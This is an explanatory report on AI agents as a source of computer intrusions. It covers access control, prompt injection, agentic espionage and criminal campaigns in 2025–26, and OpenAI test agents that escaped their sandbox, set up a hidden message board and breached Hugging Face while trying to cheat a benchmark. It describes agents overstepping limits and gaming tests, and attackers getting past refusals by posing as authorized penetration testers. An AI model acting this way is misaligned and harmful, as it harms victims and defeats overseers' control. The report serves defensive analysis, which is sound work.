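# AI agents as a source of computer intrusions, and whether uniform security rules would reduce them

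## What agents are, how access is controlled, and three ways agents lead to intrusions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools; it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Organizations use agents to write code, answer customers, approve purchases and manage calendars. Most of this work requires access to other computer systems, which makes agents a security concern. An intrusion is access to a computer system or its data that the system's owner did not authorize. Agents can lead to intrusions in three ways: attackers use them, outsiders take control of agents that someone else is running, and some agents go beyond their task without being told to. In response, security agencies have issued guidance, and legislators have proposed bills and passed laws. Much of the argument over these measures is about whether setting the same requirements for every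 firm would reduce the number of intrusions.

In this report, the developer is the organization that trains the model or builds the agent, and the deployer is the organization that runs it. Sometimes one company does both.

The terms for AI agents are still changing. In January, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked for advice on securing agents, which it described as systems that take autonomous actions with real-world effects and may be open to hijacking. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, replied in March that "AI agent" had no settled definition yet and that this was healthy in some ways. Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI agent" in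 a federal document is therefore an AI agent of any ability.

### A model, a loop, tools and credentials

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is at least one such model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives it tools, according to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also lists memory, outside data sources and planning as parts of an agent.

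The parts work in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model the goal and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to use one of them, such as a calendar search. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then requests another tool or gives a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), notes that the model may receive fresh data and context many times during one task. The agent also needs a credential for most of these steps, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission.

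An ordinary script can also use tools and credentials, but a programmer has written down its steps, so a reviewer can list beforehand every system it will touch. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that in conventional distributed systems the code fixes which component calls which and keeps the control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent decides its steps as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside information. In the paper's example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records could process them locally or send them to a hosted service. The finished report may look the same, but in the second case another company has received the data. So an agent's completing its task is no evidence that it stayed within its authority.

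### Access control for one assistant

Suppose a sales manager, Maya, has an assistant that is allowed to read her calendar and send mail for her. She asks it to find a free hour next week and propose it to a supplier.

The calendar server has to establish who is making the request, which is called authentication. Maya could give the assistant her password, and many people do something like this, but the server then cannot tell Maya and the assistant apart. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for agents, argues that shared credentials destroy accountability and that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

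Authorization is the separate decision of whether a requester may do what it asks. If the assistant tries to delete an appointment, the server may correctly identify the assistant and still refuse, because Maya allowed it only to read. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can call from the operations it may perform. A "delete" function may be in the assistant's list of tools even though no one has given it permission to use that function.

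When Maya lets the assistant act for her, she delegates part of her authority to it in a form that others can check and she can withdraw. This is usually a token, a piece of data that the assistant sends with each request. Under OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, the token can carry limits, such as "read calendar, send mail, until this evening". Maya can cancel the token without changing her password. But a common kind, the bearer token, works for anyone who has it. According to NIST, static API keys, which programs use to call online services, are worse because they don't prove who is using them and tend to give access to the whole service. People also leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

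The principle of least privilege limits a user or program to the access its current task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. For Maya's errand, that means access to one week's free and busy hours and permission to write to one supplier. ASD's ACSC and its partners give two examples of access that is too broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

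Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a script, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will choose. Booth and colleagues present this problem as an open question. Narrow permissions stop the assistant whenever the supplier suggests a video call and it needs another tool, while broad ones give it access it does not need. If Maya has to approve every extra step, she may start clicking "allow" without reading, as people do when they see too many requests. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts. Also, if the system checks permission only when the assistant starts, a message already in the queue may go out after Maya has changed her mind.

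Audit logs record who did what and when. If the assistant uses its own credential, the log shows the assistant acting for Maya, but if it uses her password, the log shows only Maya, and an investigator has to guess which of them acted. Even a good log may identify the program that sent a message without showing whose idea the message was.

Specialists regard these access controls as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all the priorities. One co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

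### Three routes to an intrusion

The routes differ in who holds the agent, whose access it uses and who bears the harm.

| Route | Who holds the agent | Whose access it uses | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker directs an agent | The attacker | Access that the attacker steals or gains through a weakness | The organization under attack and the people whose data it keeps |
| An outsider hijacks a deployed agent | The deployer | Access that the deployer or its users delegated to the agent | The deployer, its users, and others whose data or systems the agent can reach |
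| An agent exceeds its task uninstructed | The developer or deployer that runs it, or a private user | The agent's own access, plus any that it finds or gains on the way | The operator or user, or a third party with no part in the task |

**An attacker directs an agent.** CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert of 30 November 2026, reported numerous incidents at US federal bodies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. These frameworks are software packages in which a language model directs agents through stages of an attack. According to CISA, they increase the speed and scale of attacks, letting attackers reach more organizations and try more paths into each, but they don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. Maya's careful token does not restrain such an agent, because the person running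 it does not want it restrained. Access controls at the target can still obstruct it. The model's developer may also be able to refuse or cut off an attacker, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's controls.

**An outsider hijacks a deployed agent.** The supplier's reply to Maya could contain a line of white text on a white background, with an instruction for the assistant to forward her recent mail to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text or other content that it reads. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction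 to approve it.

His title compares this attack with an old one on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent that by marking the visitor's input as data, which the database then never treats as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to mark input as data. It receives Maya's request and the supplier's letter as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so there is no boundary between them inside the model. Training and filters can make an attack less likely to work, but David C doubts that they will ever rule it out.

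He would rather treat the problem as one of a confused deputy, the security term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for them. The outsider cannot send mail from Maya's account, but can trick her assistant into sending it. The mail server recognizes the assistant, finds that it may send mail, and delivers the message, so authentication and authorization have both worked as designed. One remedy he passes on is to limit the agent to a stranger's privileges while it handles that stranger's text. Maya's assistant could then read the supplier's letter but could not use her mailbox until it had finished with the letter. This would make the assistant less convenient, but the protection would not depend on the model noticing the trick.

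Prompt injection is only one way to hijack an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the audit log as the trusted agent's. An attacker who steals an agent's token can impersonate the agent without hijacking it.

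**An agent exceeds its task uninstructed.** NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies say in a footnote that an action resulting from prompt injection counts as instructed, so this kind of hijacking is not a control incident. They distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause a control incident without an intrusion.

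An agent can cause an intrusion by reaching its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, which security agencies call specification gaming. In their example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a restart. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small Australian case in which an assistant, asked to book gym classes, altered the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an example of the same problem on a far larger scale.

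Strict permissions are only a partial safeguard. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may widen its own access by exploiting a vulnerability or picking up forgotten credentials. The three US agencies tell organizations that train and test highly capable agents to expect the agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

The routes can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A log entry that shows Maya's assistant mailing a file to a stranger is equally consistent with a hijacking and an uninstructed error. An investigator needs to know what the assistant read just beforehand to tell which one happened. David C's advice to consider logging the model's full input and output, along with its tool use, would therefore help investigators as well as help catch attackers in the act.

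### Attempts and success rates

A simple sum helps in judging any proposed defence:

successful intrusions = attempts × success rate

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts and 1% succeed, causing 10 intrusions. If agents let them make ten times as many attempts and the success rate stays the same, there are 100 intrusions. If a new security rule then halves the success rate, there are 50, half as many as without the rule but still five times as many as at the start. To return to 10, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1%.

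Researchers use calculations of the same form with estimates from the field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies 10 criminal groups by 200 attacks a year each, a success probability of 0.064 and a loss of $0.8 million per successful attack. The result is 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in losses a year. Including the loss matters because a count of intrusions gives a stolen mailing list and a hospital shutdown equal weight. The paper describes the figure as a plain multiplication, without the probability distributions a fuller model would use.

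The number of attempts and their success rate may also rise together. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else met only automated scanning. Agents, he argues, make it practical to search the old web addresses and custom software of obscure firms too. If he is right, serious attempts will become more common, and more likely to succeed at firms that relied on being overlooked. The invented example, with its constant 1% success rate, would then understate the risk.

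Attempts and success rates have to be defined differently for the other two routes. With hijacked agents, an attempt is a piece of hostile content that reaches an agent, and researchers can measure the success rate by planting test content. With uninstructed agents, there is no attacker whose attempts could be counted, so the nearest equivalent is the number of tasks that agents carry out multiplied by the share in which an agent breaks into something. The number of tasks grows with every new deployment.

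### What "uniform" can mean

People who call for uniform security rules may mean rules that are uniform across firms, across US states or across countries. If a rule is uniform across firms, a bank, a software start-up and a hospital all meet the same requirement in the same form. Uniformity across states means one national rule instead of a different law in each state. Uniformity across countries can come from a treaty, an international standard or matching national laws. The main concern here is uniformity across firms, so "uniform rule" on its own means a requirement that applies in the same form to every firm in its scope.

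Rules can be uniform across jurisdictions without being uniform across firms. A single federal law could apply in every state but set heavy duties for large developers and light ones for small deployers. Similarly, in the joint guidance on adopting agents, agencies from five countries tell each organization to fit its precautions to its own security model and appetite for risk.

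## Attackers who use agents: from the espionage campaign of 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet faced an attack initiated by AI, according to Tech Digest's *Serious cyberattacks increase 50% in past year, UK security agency says* (2025). In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, some of which had breached organizations' systems. Between those dates, security companies and governments described a series of campaigns in which attackers used agents. These cases are good evidence that agents can do most of the work of an intrusion, but much weaker evidence of how many intrusions agents have added to the total.

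### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first case known in detail. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed someone using its Claude models for espionage. It named the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations.

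The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of the model, so that no single job looked malicious. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Companies commonly and legally hire specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. The request reads the same whether or not the target's owner has agreed to it, so a model that sees only the text has little evidence of whether the work is authorised. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long.

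Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps: moving from surveying a network to attacking it, using stolen credentials to get further in, and deciding which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours inside a database and the human spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The human share of the time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%. Anthropic bases its estimate on request volumes and patterns of activity and does not define the unit of work, so the percentage is best read as "most of it". The estimate also measures only labour, and people still decided in those few minutes whether the attack went ahead.

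The model made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as secret. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regards this need for checking as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have had few ways to check Anthropic's account, which names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Anthropic could see what passed through Claude but not the rest of the attackers' operation, and it has a commercial interest in the report's closing advice that security teams should use AI for defence. The evidence of automation is still fairly strong, because at its peak the campaign made several requests a second, faster than any human operator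 could type. The evidence of effectiveness is weaker. The accountancy body ICAEW, writing about the case in late 2025, discussed the model's errors alongside a Google paper that had found existing AI attack tools to be not very successful and still being tested.

Anthropic expected less skilled and poorer groups to follow. The NCSC had similarly forecast in 2025 that AI tools would very probably enable more states and criminals to break into systems by 2027. Some evidence for this appeared early in 2026. CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses presents the case as an example of AI letting unsophisticated attackers work at scale.

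### Taiwan, July 2026

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a campaign against an Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026).

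Dream reconstructed the attack from the attackers' own workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by a company that sells tools for finding security weaknesses, summarizes Dream's findings. Between 1 and 4 July the agents attacked in 12 waves, with up to eight running at once. They mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operator had built the framework from two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw.

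That headline goes further than what Taiwan has confirmed. The ministry described a hybrid of manual work and agent-assisted attacks, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by CNA, pointed out that a capable person still had to choose the target and set the objective. Tenable's term, "near-autonomous", fits both accounts. People and agents divided the work much as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign, although in Taiwan the agents also seem to have decided for themselves when to move on to new systems.

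Dream is the only company to have published a technical analysis of the archive, and it declined to share the data with Reuters. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed who was responsible. Tenable thinks the attacker was slightly more likely to be a contractor close to the Chinese state, or a patriotic hacker, than the state itself. Accounts differ on how far the attackers got. Tenable writes that the operation expanded to "reach" Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, while CNA's report of Dream's findings mentions only that the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities. Many organizations are scanned every day, and a scan is only an attempt to find a way in.

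Most of the stolen records may have taken little skill to obtain. SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* describes a database that returned more than 2,500 employee records without requiring a login. The agents got into the 85 accounts largely by guessing passwords. They also reviewed sample code for the government's shared login system, but Dream found no confirmed break-in that resulted from it.

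The attackers got their agents past the model's safeguards by presenting the operation as an authorized security test. Tenable calls this technique novel, but GTG-1002 had used it on Claude ten months earlier. The repetition suggests that a model's refusals don't reliably stop an attacker who has a plausible explanation.

### The autumn campaigns

By the autumn, attackers could download a framework instead of having to build one, as the operator in Taiwan had done. Cairn and ARTEX, two open-source packages that use agents to carry out penetration tests, both became available for free during 2026.

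Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes an investigation that Amazon published on 20 November. Starting on 8 September, an operator used Cairn agents to attack universities in East Asia outside mainland China. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses and the goal of gaining command-level access to the machines. Amazon could read these instructions because the operator had left the Cairn server open to the internet without a password. According to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*, Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, citing the language of the prompts, the time zone of the records and the choice of targets.

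Much of the campaign failed. At one university the agents took 148 actions over about 16 hours trying to take control of a database server that accepted connections without a login, but did not succeed. They then tried other services on the same network and failed there too. In another attempt they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers and tested more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over six hours, none of which worked.

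The agents got in through MONAI Label, an open-source program that helps researchers annotate medical images. They found a zero-day, a flaw that nobody had reported before. They took about 11 minutes to go from examining the program's interface to writing files onto the server, and in a later session they used the flaw to gain full control of the machine. The human operator stepped in for one session to give the agents a connection into a second university that ran the same software. Amazon's analysts believe the operator had broken in there using the same flaw.

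Other reports in November describe different attackers. On 5 November Microsoft described an agent that searched public code for exposed credentials and five minutes later was extracting data from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that a security team could meet a five-minute target for acknowledging alerts and still lose the data. The article also warns that a single case cannot show how fast such attacks usually are.

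On 13 November Amazon reported on campaigns that ran on ARTEX. Between 3 October and 5 November, agents had contacted decoy servers that Amazon had disguised as services for reaching language models, and their requests included records of their own work. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that in the largest campaign, the agents stole API keys for AI services, pooled the ones that worked, and used them to run the models needed for further theft. Running a model is one of the main costs of an automated attack, and because the victims paid it, the attackers had less reason to limit the number of attempts.

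The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of them. In a related case at the internet company Cloudflare, attackers with a stolen access token sent about 400 requests within an hour to copy databases, but Cloudflare did not confirm whether any returned data, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

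The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an advisory on the same day as Amazon's ARTEX report. According to Eurasia Review, the advisory warned that attackers had used agentic security-testing tools against financial companies in South Korea and targets in other industries. On 24 November, the NCSC said that it had seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September and that organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving these tools. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some services went down and attackers breached some systems. The attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers. Anthropic banned attackers' accounts in 2025, but the developer of an open model has no account to ban.

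### How often the attempts succeed

A few investigators have counted failures as well as successes. The security firm NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels in October and tied them to three criminal groups. The largest group had run over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against American, Japanese and Australian targets, and roughly one task in ten reached its goal. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, tracked a suspected Chinese group that ran 25 Cairn operations against semiconductor, defence and civil society organizations and breached 10 of them. If Anthropic's "handful" means three to five, GTG-1002 succeeded against 10 to 17% of its targets.

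These rates are not directly comparable because NorForge counted tasks and Unit 42 counted organizations. A task can reach its goal without the whole attack succeeding. The groups also pursued different targets and presumably chose them with different degrees of care. Most attempts failed in both cases, but a low success rate can still produce many victims. Gambit Security examined a campaign against online shops and found that an operator using Cairn and two other open-source tools had compromised at least 27 companies and stolen more than 600,000 valid card records.

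All such counts call for caution, for two reasons. First, investigators found many of these operations because the attackers were careless. Amazon and NorForge came across unprotected Cairn servers, Gambit worked from an attacker's staging server, and Dream recovered an entire workspace. Attackers who secure their own machines are probably missing from the sample, and they may also be better at breaking into other people's. Second, an agent's own records may overstate its success, as Claude's did in 2025, so a sound count needs confirmation from the organization that holds the data.

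It also matters which part of the work the agent did. Unit 42 found the workspace of a lone operator, apparently in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, who used Hermes Agent to scan for vulnerable systems. The operator stole data from three targets and ran commands on 11 others, but Tenable's summary attributes those successes to manual work. Counting the whole case as an AI intrusion would credit the agent with break-ins that a person carried out.

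The speeds in the headlines are also unrepresentative. NorForge's successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average. The five minutes in Microsoft's case and the 11 minutes at the university cover only the fastest part of each attack, and the agents at the universities had already spent most of a day failing. Tewari's *Agentic AI* repeats a claim by the founder of the security firm TrustedSec that a group of agents stole an unnamed client's data and deployed ransomware in 14 minutes, but there is no public evidence to check it against. An organization that can respond within a few hours would be too late in the fastest cases but could still interrupt many of the slower ones.

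### Familiar weaknesses and a new flaw

In nearly all these cases the agents exploited weaknesses that security specialists have warned about for decades. The NCSC stated that none of the vulnerabilities in the incidents it had seen was new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that many came from maintenance that organizations had put off for years, rather than from software bugs. Typical examples are weak passwords and systems exposed to the internet unnecessarily. Unit 42 lists similar weaknesses for its 10 breaches: weak credentials, ways around a login, and old vulnerabilities. According to the NCSC, agents have changed the speed, persistence and cost of searching for such weaknesses. A neglected server that once went unnoticed for years may now be attacked within minutes.

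Installing updates promptly could not have prevented the MONAI Label attack, which makes it the hardest case for the obvious advice to do the basic work organizations have neglected. The attack took place in September, but the developers did not release a corrected version until 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). Every user of the program was left with the flaw for more than ten weeks.

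Other basic measures could have helped even then. The developers now advise users to keep the server off untrusted networks, turn on its login, and run it under an account with limited privileges. The agents reached the program from the internet, and they gained full control because it was running with the machine's highest privileges. Restricting who could connect would have made the flaw harder to reach, and limiting the program's privileges would have reduced what the agents could do after exploiting it. Basic precautions can therefore help against a new vulnerability, although one case cannot show how often they would be enough.

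Security companies disagree about what else defenders should do. Unit 42 stresses managing accounts and passwords, exposing fewer systems, and updating regularly. Gambit argues that fast updates are no longer enough and wants companies to prove they can restore their most important systems during an attack. Amazon recommends automating the response to the clearest warning signs, with people supervising the results. All three sell or provide services in this market, but their advice also reflects the different attacks they studied.

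### Whether intrusions have risen

The newest annual figures do not show an overall rise that could be attributed to agents. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. For the previous year, TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the agency handled 429 incidents, nearly half of them nationally significant.

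If the NCSC counted both years in the same way, the incidents it handled fell by about a fifth, and the nationally significant ones fell from around 200 to 80. The reporting year ended just before the increase that the NCSC dates to September, which may help explain why the totals fell in a year when attackers took up agents. Nationally significant incidents had more than doubled in the year to 2025, before the agency had seen any AI-initiated attacks. Ransomware gangs and hostile states can evidently change the total a lot without agents, so even a sharp rise next year would not by itself show that agents were the cause.

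A 2026 IBM study found that attacks on public-facing software grew by 44% in a year. The Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, which cites the study, says that many of these attacks used AI but gives no proportion. It is therefore unclear how much of the growth came from agents.

On 5 November, South Korea's Financial Services Commission reported 40 hacking incidents at 37 financial companies in the five weeks from 30 September. The figure covers every hacking incident reported in the sector, whatever the method, so it is not a count of AI attacks. The FBI's advisory a week later named South Korean financial institutions among the victims of agentic tools, and at least some of the 40 incidents may have involved agents, but nobody has published the number. The total also can't show an increase without a figure for an ordinary five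 weeks.

Counts of attempts can be even less useful. Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. At that scale, most "attacks" must be automated probes that achieve nothing. The July campaign, which reportedly took control of 85 government accounts, would not be noticeable in such a total. Lists of AI incidents have the opposite problem of being short, and they also mix different kinds of events. Tenable's list of seven, for example, includes a model that escaped from a safety test with no attacker involved.

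Some confirmed intrusions by agents might have happened without them. Taiwan's personnel database was unprotected, so a person or an ordinary scanning program might have emptied it later. The case that agents increase the number of intrusions is stronger for organizations that no one would have bothered to attack by hand. Gambit thinks few human attackers would have sustained the work that the tools did in the campaign against online shops. This supports the argument by Florian Roth and others that agents make obscure targets worth pursuing.

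On present evidence, attackers have made more attempts with agents since September 2026, and some have succeeded. At least a few of the victims would probably have escaped otherwise. Whether the total number of intrusions has risen is still unknown. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the coming months, which he attributes to weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for too long. The agency's next annual figures, for the year to August 2027, will be the first to cover the autumn campaigns. They will settle the matter only if investigators also record which incidents involved an agent and what the agent did.

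## Agents that broke in without being told to: the Hugging Face breach and other laboratory incidents of 2026

People chose the targets in the campaigns described so far, but in July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and the agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on the test. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

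The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these incidents. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account based on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI.

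### The test and its limits

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were told to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests in order to measure the models' full ability.

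OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal server that could reach the internet. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server. They also found that they could leave notes for one another on it without any hacking.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Roughly 1,200 found the improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

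### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had started in May, in training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to online files that it could not open. It tried to get online through the software server and failed. Four days later an agent missing a different file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden access.

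On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July.

A second alarm on 5 July led responders to an unauthorized user account and other signs that the agents controlled the server. The responders took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response still did not know how much the agents were communicating, and within a day the agents had a new message board.

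Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company partly concedes this, writing that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. Its handling of the 27 June alarm is hard to excuse even without hindsight, because staff had correctly identified what was happening.

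### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next day an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data. After a second agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds of others stopped work on their own projects and joined in. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

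By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. The company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five customer datasets among the material the agents accessed. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption under a misleadingly harmless description, but the change never reached the live service.

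Some of the weaknesses resemble those in the criminal campaigns. Users had left credentials in public, and the agents launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. Other steps relied on previously unreported flaws at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort its security alerts, discovered the intrusion itself from a combination of signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyze the attackers' logs with commercial models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. OpenAI had turned off such safeguards for the attacking agents, so in this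 case the safeguards hindered only the defenders.

When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's written report gives 17 July, which is probably the better date because OpenAI had three more weeks to check it.

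On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI that agents were breaking into its own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. The two companies were evidently investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all use of the research model.

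### Reconciling the dates and counts

Published accounts give different lengths for the attack because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face's timeline runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (UTC), about four and a half days, and includes the agents' escape and preparations. OpenAI starts its timeline on 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet, and dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the time inside Hugging Face's systems at about two and a half days.

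noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions for 9 July, 1,135 for the 10th, 7,677 for the 11th, 3,892 for the 12th and 1,130 for the 13th. These add up to 17,613, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600. More than a quarter of the actions took place before 11 July, when the agents were not yet inside. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on a machine that the agents had used, so the total covers only those it could recover.

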